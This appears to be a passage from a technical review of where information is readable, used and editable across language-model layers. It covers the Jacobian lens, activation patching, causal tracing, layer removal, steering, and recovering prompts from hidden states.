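|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
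| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | yes (it contains a French sentence) | yes |

Across eight passages, answers to the first kinds of question followed the swap on nearly every trial, while continuing the passage and spotting the change of language hardly did. The language's name appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all these tasks. The readout alone would therefore have shown the same layers to be informative for every task, but not which tasks depended on them.

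In another case, line length entered the J-space only when a question required it. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking line length. While it did this, the lens readout contained almost no numbers, and a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

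In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, across layer ranges of different widths. With the widest range, accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice exams, sentiment and finding answers in a passage stayed close to normal. They call the largely unaffected tasks automatic and the others flexible, but they cannot predict which group a new task will belong to. They also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but then the distinction wouldn't explain why removing the vectors affects some tasks and not others.

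*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a decision task in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, largely bypassed the J-space. The edits covered layers 19 to 30, or 59% to 94% of the depth. Without any edit, the model accepted in 46.7% of cases. Swapping only the J-space part of the state left acceptance between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether that part consisted of 5 lens vectors or 200. Swapping the rest of the state reduced acceptance to zero, as did swapping the whole state. The layers the lens picks out therefore did matter for this decision, but through the part of the state outside the J-space.

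### What the lens cannot see

Each lens vector belongs to one token, so the lens has no single vector for "photosynthesis" or "prompt injection". Gurnee and colleagues also tried a template lens, which gets a vector for each of about 12,700 words by averaging the hidden states from passages that lead up to the word. On questions with an unspoken step of one to four tokens, the template lens worked about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the step got longer. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the unspoken step, as the tuned lens does.

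The lens also gives only a list of words. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them.

The J-space accounts for little of the variation in a model's hidden states. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position in the band, and they explain less than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. That small part can still strongly affect the model's output. In one experiment, researchers divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which had 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside. They then swapped each part to try to change which item the model said it was thinking of. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. However, a probe can use the whole hidden state, and its best layer may depend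 mostly on information that the lens does not capture. There is therefore no strong reason to expect a probe's layer curve to follow the boundaries of the band.

The boundaries are less clear in some of Anthropic's other models, where Gurnee and colleagues report that the transition can be more gradual or contain smaller blocks. They also report that sampling only 25 layers makes the transition look sharper than it is. They do not know whether the J-space is really almost empty in the early layers or the lens fails there because those layers are so far from the output.

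### Open-weight models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's weights, but Anthropic released code for the lens, and others applied it to public models. Within days of the lens paper, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a version for 12 models, including Gemma and Llama, in *Welcome to the J-Space*.

The most detailed test is in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026). Wang and Reid asked Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, what the largest land animal eats. They then looked for related words, such as "mammal", that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. These words were absent below layer 20 and appeared across layers 24 to 48, or 38% to 75% of the depth. This lower boundary is close to the one in Sonnet 4.5, but it comes from a single prompt.

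The upper boundary is much less certain and seems to depend on the prompt. In the last eight layers of Qwen, the unspoken words still filled 37 slots (a slot is one layer at one position), compared with 42 in the whole supposed band, layers 24 to 48. They were therefore more common per layer at the end than in the band. On a prompt about a sport, however, they filled 123 slots in the band and none in the last eight layers.

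Wang and Reid also tested two transformers that reuse the same layers several times. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and a middle band appeared in every pass. Huginn, which repeated a core of four layers 16 times in this experiment, had no fixed band. The lens could read Huginn's states only within one or two repetitions of its target layer, and when Wang and Reid chose an earlier target, the readable region moved with it. With unevenly spaced targets, concepts seemed to build up with depth, but when they fitted a lens to the end of every repetition, there was almost no buildup through most of the core.

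In Huginn, the apparent band resulted from the distance between the layer and the lens's target. This explanation is less likely for Qwen, where the lens could still carry the unspoken concept "Italy" across 39 layers. But the average effect at that distance was so weak that the lens's top token matched the model's prediction only 2% of the time. Fitting lenses from the early layers to a target in the middle of the model could test the early boundary by showing whether readable concepts then appear in earlier layers.

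Other studies have taken the lens beyond text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models agree approximately, up to a rotation, and extends the finding to video models. This agreement concerns how the lens vectors are arranged, so it does not show that the bands lie at the same depth. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that take images as well as text. They found that swapping concepts had similar effects across several model families, but that the models organised these concepts differently internally. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failure on that much older model.

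Some researchers already treat the boundaries from Sonnet 4.5 as a general rule. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) converted the band at 38–92% of the depth into layers 24 to 58 of a model with 63 lens layers and averaged its readouts over that range. Fixing the range in advance keeps researchers from choosing layers that suit their labels, but it assumes the band is in the same place in both models. The band also covers more than half of the network, so a layer chosen at random would fall inside it more often than not. Ma and colleagues' plateau in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 57% to 82% of the depth, lies entirely within the band, but this is only weak evidence that the two methods found the same thing.

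## Where information is readable, where it is used and where it can be changed

Even within one model, the layer where a probe best reads a piece of information may not be needed to produce the output, and editing the information there may not change the output. Suppose a six-layer model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In layer 2, the feed-forward network adds the city to the residual stream at "Needle". In layer 4, attention copies it to the last token, and the remaining layers only raise the probability of "Seattle".

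A probe on the states at "Needle" finds the city at every layer from 2 to 6, so noise may decide which layer scores best. Replacing the state at "Needle" with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris" at any layer up to 3. From layer 4 onwards, the replacement has no effect because attention has already copied the city. Removing a whole layer destroys the answer only if it is layer 2 or 4. The three methods could easily lead to layers 6, 3 and 2 even though all their results are correct.

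*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model that takes images as well as text. Setting the states at all image positions to zero was catastrophic in early layers, but after layer 12 it hardly affected the coherence of the generated text. By then the model has probably moved the image information it uses to other positions, though coherent text could still describe the image wrongly.

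### Replacing, blocking and removing

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a source prompt and a base prompt, and copies a hidden state from the source run into the base run. The later layers then run as usual. If p is the probability of the source prompt's answer, the effect is

effect = (p_patched − p_base) / (p_source − p_base).

An effect of 1 means that the copied state was enough to give the source's answer its original probability. If the prompts have the same length and the researcher copies the states at all positions, the effect is 1 at every layer because those states fully determine the next-token prediction. A patching curve therefore depends on which positions the researcher copies.

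The curve also depends on how much computation follows the patched layer. Later layers can amplify a change made in the middle of the network and spread it to other positions, while a change after the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position. Ma and colleagues warn that middle layers may look important simply because they are easy to patch. Comparing each patch with a random change of the same size at the same layer helps to distinguish a layer's importance from how easy it is to patch.

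Path blocking tests a single route between an earlier and a later part of the model. The researcher changes the earlier part, but gives the later part the input it would have received along that route without the change. The mediated fraction is

(Δ_total − Δ_blocked) / Δ_total,

where the two Δs are the effects on the output with the route open and blocked. If a change raises an answer's probability by 0.40, and by only 0.10 with the route blocked, the route mediates 75% of the effect. Backup routes can make this fraction far too low. If two routes carry the same information and either is enough, blocking one at a time gives a mediated fraction of zero for both, although blocking them together would remove the whole effect.

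Layer removal sets a layer's weights to zero, so that the layer adds nothing to the residual stream, and measures the loss of accuracy. It tests what the layer computes rather than what information passes through it. In the Space Needle example, layer 3 is unnecessary although the state there contains the city. Removal can also exaggerate a layer's role. Later layers then receive states unlike those in training, which may reduce accuracy even if the removed layer had little to do with the task.

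### Causal tracing and the editing mismatch

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a form of patching designed to find where a model recalls a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and tests whether it helps with editing. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which stops the model from giving the right answer, and then restores one state from the clean run. For a prompt about the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten, which makes the location less precise.

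On average, the largest effects came from early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues used this result to choose which layers to edit with their method, ROME. ROME makes a small change to the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location for a landmark. By default, it edits layer 6 in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

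ROME works well there, but individual facts differ widely from the average. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The strength of a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the success of an edit at that layer, and the correlation was close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if tracing shows where to edit.

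They then edited each fact at nine different layers and tested what predicted success, measured as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the failure of edits at the last layer.

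The result also held where editing success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with the same noise that tracing uses. Results were similar with a second model, a second dataset and another way of locating facts, so they are unlikely to be specific to one set-up, though both models are small by current standards.

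Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up a fact over many layers, and that an edit to almost any of them can override the rest. But they note that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so where new information enters should matter. Tracing did help in choosing which token to edit. ROME works better when it edits the representation at the last subject token, the position tracing identified, than at other tokens.

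### The "Hidden APIs" interventions

The coding results of Ma and colleagues did not show whether the model itself uses the compact Shared code or only an outside encoder can. To test this, they inserted the code from a donor prompt into a base prompt at the same layer and position. They scored how often the model then gave the answer implied by the donor's state, how much unrelated information from the base prompt survived, and how rarely the output unnecessarily copied names or values from the donor.

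| Measure | No intervention (calculated) | Shared | Local | Mixture | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target correct | 0 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated information preserved | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| No unnecessary copying | 1 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Composite | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Shared is well ahead on all three measures. Their average, the composite, is much less informative, because an intervention that did nothing would score 0.67 whenever the donor and base require different answers. The printed composites are also slightly lower than the average of their components, by more than rounding can explain.

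The preprint gives only the composite score for its test of whether a code can move between task families. The score was 0.88 for donors from the same family, 0.78 for donors from another family and 0.53 for matched random donors. A score of 0.78 is possible with a target correctness of only 0.34 if every other component is perfect. According to the supplement, transplants between families often preserve the format and context but fail to produce the intended answer. Transfer between families could therefore be much weaker than it appears from the 0.78 score.

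Transplants scored 0.81 to 0.88 when the donor's role matched the operation that followed, but most mismatched pairs scored between 0.00 and 0.06. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence of precision, but separate stores for each operation would produce the same pattern. The result therefore doesn't help to show that many operations read one stored form.

Path blocking gives better evidence that the model uses the identified paths. Blocking 25 of them removed an average of 0.749 of the effect, compared with 0.150 for 25 control paths matched for the distance between layers, the size of the intervention and how easy they were to patch. These controls make it unlikely that the difference comes only from general damage or from the amount of computation downstream. The identified paths may still carry several similar codes side by side.

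The supplement also lists the layers where these routes are most concentrated, without naming the model. The main source layers are 11, 13, 14, 15 and 18, and the main receiving layers are 22 to 26. If the model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, only layers 18, 22 and 23 fall within the band of high Sharedness Gain, layers 16 to 23. Layer 19, where the gain peaks, is in neither list. If the model writes the shared state mainly up to layer 18 and starts to use it around layer 22, the state would be most complete between those layers, which could explain the peak. A researcher looking for the computation that writes the state would do better to study layer 13 than layer 19.

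At layer 19, Ma and colleagues also compared their Shared code with the J-space, the part of the state that the Jacobian lens can express in a few words. In a plot of transplant scores, the J-space is at about 82, the Shared code at about 80, features from a sparse autoencoder or a related method at about 62, and random directions at about 41. Ma and colleagues call the J-space and the Shared code practically equivalent, but they describe the equivalence test as non-significant. Such a test establishes equivalence only if its result is significant, so either the wording is wrong or the test left the question open. The two scores are still close, which suggests that both methods found parts of the state with similar influence on later operations, though not necessarily the same part.

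### Removing layers for mathematics, recall and retrieval

Mathematics seems to depend on a few layers much more than factual recall does. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 60–80% when they removed the most critical layers (23 in Qwen, 15 and 18 in Llama). On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10–30%. Removing layer 1 in Qwen, or either of the first two layers in Llama, stopped the models from producing coherent text.

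The critical layers were the same in the base models and in versions further trained by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). They were also the same across levels of difficulty. The drops are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights or one kind of problem.

But the contrast with factual recall may be partly due to answer length. A worked solution can take hundreds of tokens, and the model computes each one without the removed layer. If the removal caused a fatal error at 1% of tokens, a 200-token solution would avoid one 13% of the time and a five-token answer 95% of the time. This could make mathematics look more sensitive to the removal even if both tasks used the layer equally. Answer length wouldn't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than most other layers, so some specialisation is still likely.

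Nepal and colleagues also grouped the tokens of a long prompt by how similar their states were, and compared the groups at each layer with those at the first layer. On mathematics, the groups changed most around the critical layers, while on TriviaQA they changed little. This fits the idea that the critical layers combine different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. But the analysis used only one prompt per task, and Nepal and colleagues present it as exploratory.

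The way researchers score answers can also change which layers look critical. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using three scoring methods. Two methods compare the probabilities that the model assigns to given answers, and the third has the model write its answer. With the first two, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model wrote its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in its score.

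Scoring by probability requires only that the model assign the right option a higher probability than the others. To write a correct answer, the model must also generate a sensible sequence of tokens and finish in a format the scoring software can parse. A deep layer could be essential for writing the answer but contribute little to determining which answer is correct.

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval rely on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones, but most of their tests changed the scoring method along with the task. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a value by its key, removing one of its first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, while removing later layers made almost no difference. They scored both this test and their commonsense knowledge test using probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models instead wrote out their solutions.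 Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply lowered its accuracy on these problems, by more than 0.5 in the worst cases.

One of their tests, the multiple-choice set MathQA, scores mathematics by probability. Removing an early layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on it by at most 0.06 to 0.08, and smaller losses continued into the middle layers. The losses spread over slightly more layers than for commonsense knowledge, but they were far smaller than on GSM8K. A fair comparison would score retrieval and mathematics in both ways.

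### Reading against steering

Steering means adding a fixed direction to the hidden states while the model generates text, for example to make the text more joyful. Researchers often choose the layer for this by probe accuracy. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested that habit on three models that take text, audio and images. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for neutral samples from the average for an emotion and removed the two directions that dominate all the states. They then added the result at 12% of the current state's length, and a separate classifier judged the emotion in the generated text. These are the best layers, numbered from 0:

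| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen, a third method, the logit lens, points to yet another layer. The word for the emotion typically entered the lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23, after the best layer for steering and before the best layer for the probe. Wang and colleagues propose that steering works best once the model has a stable representation of the emotion but has not yet selected particular words.

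They report that steering in the right zone is 26 times as effective as steering at the probe's best layer, but this compares steering four layers with steering one. When only one layer was steered, the classifier's probability of joy rose by 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27, a ratio of about seven. Steering in a random direction at layer 27 also raised it by 0.02, so steering there had no detectable effect.

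The seven-layer gap in Qwen also depends on a nearly flat probe curve. The probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20, where steering worked best, so choosing the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would have given a good layer for steering. The probes were also trained on audio or images and tested on text, so the peak at layer 27 shows where emotion transfers best between media. A probe trained on text might have peaked elsewhere.

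Before comparing the models, Wang and colleagues defined a mismatch between probe accuracy and steering as either a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers between their peaks. All three models met only the second criterion. The positive correlations suggest that probe accuracy is a rough guide to steering, even though the two peak at different layers.

Their other claim, that the best steering layer always lies in a narrow band between 48% and 74% of the depth, is weaker. Three depths chosen at random would lie that close together about 17% of the time. In MiniCPM, steering had no clear effect on joy at four layers, three of which were in or very near this band, so that model's apparent best layer may mostly reflect noise.

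Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering worked best much later. He tested prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and measured how much steering raised the probability of a chosen answer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering at the middle layer had no effect on any of five kinds of prompt and worked only in late layers such as layer 22. The information was readable much earlier, with a non-linear probe recovering 91% of the answers at layer 5 on sequences such as days of the week.

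The logit lens was a much better guide. Its accuracy was zero up to layer 15 on all five kinds of prompt. Across layers, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering. Lens accuracy and the steering effect both tend to rise with depth, and when Billa controlled for this, the pooled correlation was 0.51. Some agreement is to be expected, because the lens and the measured effect both use the model's unembedding matrix.

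Much of the difference between Billa's late layers and the middle-to-late layers of Wang and colleagues probably comes from what each study measured. Steering near the output can directly raise the score of one token. Changing the tone of up to 80 tokens may work better with earlier steering, because several later layers can still use the new information. *Line of Sight* steered image positions and found that early layers worked best, as one would expect if later layers no longer use information from those positions. Very early steering can be unreliable, though. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered the last token at every layer of two text models and found more erratic effects in early layers.

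A steered layer can also seem useless because later layers undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at layer 9 did not change the model's behaviour, even though probes for all the subjects tested were close to their best there. Probes on later layers showed that the steering had worked at first but that its effect faded within a few layers. The study attributes this to self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for a disturbance. Steering a range of layers did change the output. A sweep that steers one layer at a time would have missed this, so sweeps should also include ranges of layers. Each candidate should be scored on validation prompts by its effect on the output, and that effect should be compared with the effect of steering in random directions by the same amount.

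## What early and final layers still contain

Layers outside the middle band often get low scores, but a low score can result from how it is calculated, the reader used or the token chosen, so the layer may still contain the information.

### Low scores with the information still there

Sharedness Gain is a difference between two code lengths, so it is zero whenever they are equal. Suppose the Shared and Local codes of Ma and colleagues both use 1.0 nat per answer at layer 4, while at layer 19 Shared uses 1.3 and Local 1.5. If the other two codes are longer, the gain is 0 at layer 4 and 0.2 at layer 19, even though the answers take fewer nats to encode from layer 4. The gain would also be 0 if both codes used 3.0 nats because the layer held nothing useful. Plotting the two code lengths separately would distinguish these cases.

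A linear probe can miss information entirely, as it did at layer 1 in the example with red and blue tokens, where no linear probe could succeed. We can code the two colours as numbers *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, and let the property be whether their signs differ (the "exclusive or" of logic). The probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c. Its average output is *c* both for the two states with matching signs and for the two with different signs, so no weights can put one pair above a threshold and the other below it.

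The information may also be at another token. Take the prompt "Anna lives in Oslo. Anna's home city is", with the city drawn from ten equally likely ones. At the embeddings, a probe on the city's own token scores 100% and a probe on "is" scores 10%. If attention copies the city to "is" in layer 12, probe accuracy at "is" jumps to 100% in that layer, although the information was already present at the city's token.

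Real models are less tidy because attention mixes a little of every earlier token into the last position from layer 1 onwards. Even in an early layer, the state at "is" would probably differ slightly between Oslo and Paris.

### Why different prompts give different states

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token state in the last layer. A map is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. The theorem covers left-to-right transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head in every layer. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one, and training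 must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ, let r be the last-token state and

f(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

Because f is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass that token's embedding through unchanged separate them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Training could change this only by mapping a set of weights with positive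 volume into a set with zero volume, which the proof also rules out.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer. At any given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights, or collisions occur only for a set of weights with zero volume. At the bare embeddings, prompts of equal length that end in the same token always collide, but from layer 1 onwards attention can separate them.

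### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries a candidate token, runs the model up to that layer and compares the result with the observed state. When they match, it keeps the token and moves to the next position. In the worst case it tries every token in the vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to try likely tokens first.

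In GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not depend on guessing plausible text. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

These results show that a layer's states together still contain the prompt, as the data-processing inequality would lead one to expect if the last layer's states contain it. They do not test the stronger claim about the last token, because at each step SIPIT already has the earlier tokens and must identify only one more. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last token's state alone to future work.

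For the last token, they instead searched for collisions. They took 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, and measured the smallest distance between any two last-token states:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

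All of these are far above the paper's collision threshold of 0.000001. A separate comparison in the paper gives 1.274 for Llama's last layer and 1.136 for Mistral's, so the exact values are uncertain.

The distances between prompts in the table grow with depth, but the states themselves also get longer. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states, the results stayed roughly level across the layers of Llama and Qwen models. Relative to the length of their states, early and final layers therefore keep prompts about equally far apart.

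Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) show in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that a recovery score can depend strongly on the search. They used only GPT-2's last layer and ten-token prompts. For each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding until it reproduced the observed state, then tested the real tokens nearest to it. They recovered 35% of prompts exactly with 600 adjustment steps and 100 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Both tests used the same layer and type of text, but different numbers of prompts.

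Most of the errors were common function words with a preceding space, whose embeddings lie close to many others. Content words were recovered almost perfectly. When the search chose a wrong token, running the model on it produced a state that clearly differed from the observed one. The observed state therefore contained enough information to distinguish the right token from the wrong one, but the search had not found the right one. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods.

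### Finite precision

The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with weights rounded to 4 bits and found no collisions. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from each of two such models. However, this is a mild test, because the states can still take finely spaced values when the weights are rounded.

Von Strauss rounded the states instead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no states collided at 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding to a grid with spacing δ moves each number by at most δ/2 and a state of *d* numbers by at most δ√d/2, so two states stay distinct if they are more than δ√d apart. For Llama, √d is 64. If R is the largest number in any state at a layer, the 4-bit spacing is 2R/15, and this bound guarantees that the states stay distinct only if R is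 less than about an eighth of the smallest distance between them. By von Strauss's estimates, the deeper layers do not meet this condition.

The grid's spacing depends on the largest number in the layer, so a few outliers make the grid coarse for all the other numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that final layers hold less about the prompt. Von Strauss notes that a better choice of scale could reduce the distortion.

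A counting argument sets a harder limit on what one state can hold. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that at precision ε, a transformer can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts of m tokens, where each embedding has *d* numbers and length at most *r*. A similar count applies to hidden states. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so an arbitrary token takes about 17 bits. One state can therefore identify at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens, far fewer than the model accepts. Among longer prompts, some must share the same last-token state at this precision. The limit doesn't affect SIPIT in the same way, because every added token also adds a state.

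### Present but hard to read

Long before a state reaches that limit, its contents may be impossible to read in practice. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the whole input from just the last token's state in the last layer. The decoder recovered these shares of tokens from ordinary web text:

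| Input length | BERT large | Llama, 1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 tokens | 11.6% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 tokens | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 tokens | 6.0% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

Badger also tested a smaller transformer on 512-token inputs. The decoder recovered 5.0% of tokens when the transformer was trained on next-token prediction and 4.7% when its weights were random. Much of the 5% recovered from the larger models may therefore come from guessing common words.

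A weak decoder could also produce low scores, so Badger tried the method on an autoencoder, a model trained to reproduce its own input. A new decoder trained on the frozen autoencoder recovered 33.5% of tokens, compared with 43.3% for the decoder trained alongside it. The method evidently misses some recoverable information, but probably not enough to explain a score of 5%. Next-token training seems to leave most of a long input hard to read from its last token. The experiment covers only the last layer, so a middle layer might do better.

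Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing." This holds in the idealised model for everything the prompt determines. It also holds for a network with random weights, so the presence of information doesn't show that the model has computed anything with it.

Using a more powerful probe does not solve this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted non-linear maps can align any algorithm with any neural network. In its experiments, such maps achieved near-perfect alignment even with randomly initialised networks. The proof assumes that every layer keeps all inputs distinct, which connects it directly to the injectivity theorem. If a large probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the researcher should therefore also run the large probe on a randomly initialised network of the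 same design.

### Early layers

Each token is easy to identify from its state in the layers nearest the input, as Voita and Titov's control task showed for ELMo, but it is hard to tell from these states what the whole sentence is about.

Early layers also need information about position. Without it, the first attention layer would average the same set of vectors for "today" in "dog bites man today" and "man bites dog today", and the resulting states would be identical. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, while Llama applies position inside attention, so a probe's failure to find a token's position in Llama's bare embeddings does not mean the model ignores word order.

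When a word spans several tokens, the model also has to combine them. It could plausibly do this with attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token, like those Trott located in Pythia. A probe for the whole word at its last token would probably improve at the depth where such heads appear, even though all the word's tokens are in the input from the start.

Some syntax can also be read from early layers, at least in easy examples. Tenney and colleagues attributed BERT's early gains to such examples. An early layer could have a low average score and still handle simple sentences well.

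Later layers can use what early layers computed only if it is still in the residual stream. Attention in layer 20 reads the states that enter layer 20 at all earlier positions, not those that entered layer 2. The recovery experiments suggest that word identity survives. Even in GPT-2's last layer, the state at each position identifies the token there once the earlier tokens are known. Later layers could therefore look up an exact word from the prompt at its original position, although the experiments do not show that they do.

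### Final layers

The final layer's state must contain everything the model needs for its next-token probabilities, because the unembedding calculates them from that state alone. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While the model counts, the Jacobian lens shows words such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway" in the middle layers, and the next token in the last few layers.

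This switch does not show that the other concepts have disappeared, because the lens's output has to approach the model's own prediction near the last layer. A probe trained on the last layer might still find that the model was halfway through its count. Showing that the last layers remove a concept would require several kinds of probe that can no longer detect it there, at any token position that had it before.

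The model's confidence in its next token can also be computed exactly from the final layer. If three possible tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 67%. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 put the tokens in the same order but give the first 87%. That confidence may not be justified, and a probe for correctness could work best at another layer.

The last layer scored best on a few of the tasks discussed so far: next-token prediction, Chang and colleagues' familiar number progressions, image labelling in most of the image models, the fit of Whisper's encoder to brain scans, and Wang and colleagues' emotion probe on Qwen2.5-Omni.

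Some of these tasks closely resemble what the model was trained to do, so it is unsurprising that the last layer works well for them, though BEiT's image labelling is an exception. The last layer is rarely the best for ordinary text-embedding tasks.

### The unreadable first third

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails there or the model has not yet formed concepts that can be expressed in words.

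The lens could fail in early layers because their states pass through most of the network before they affect the output, so their effects may depend heavily on the text and cancel out when averaged. But the failure can't be complete, since the lens can detect a country named in the input after only a few layers.

The experiment with mixed country names gives some support to late formation, because the whole state, measured without the lens, settled on one country only from about layer 38. Late formation seems slightly more likely for concepts that the model has to work out, but the evidence is indirect because the countries in this experiment were already in the input.

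A better test would use a concept that the prompt describes but does not name. For example, "the fourth planet from the Sun" describes Mars, and replacing "fourth" with "second" gives Venus. A researcher could train a linear probe in each early layer to identify the planet from the activations at the word "Sun", then test it on planets described in new ways. The probe should also outperform one trained on an untrained copy of the model, because even a random network keeps the prompt's words distinguishable.

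The next step would be to swap the probe's directions for Mars and Venus in an early layer and ask about the planet's colour and number of moons. If the answers changed to fit Venus, and "Venus" appeared in the lens readout at later layers, then the early layer already contained the concept in a usable form and the lens failed to detect it. If the probe did no better than on the untrained copy, and only changing the word "fourth" affected the answers, the better explanation would be that the concept forms late.

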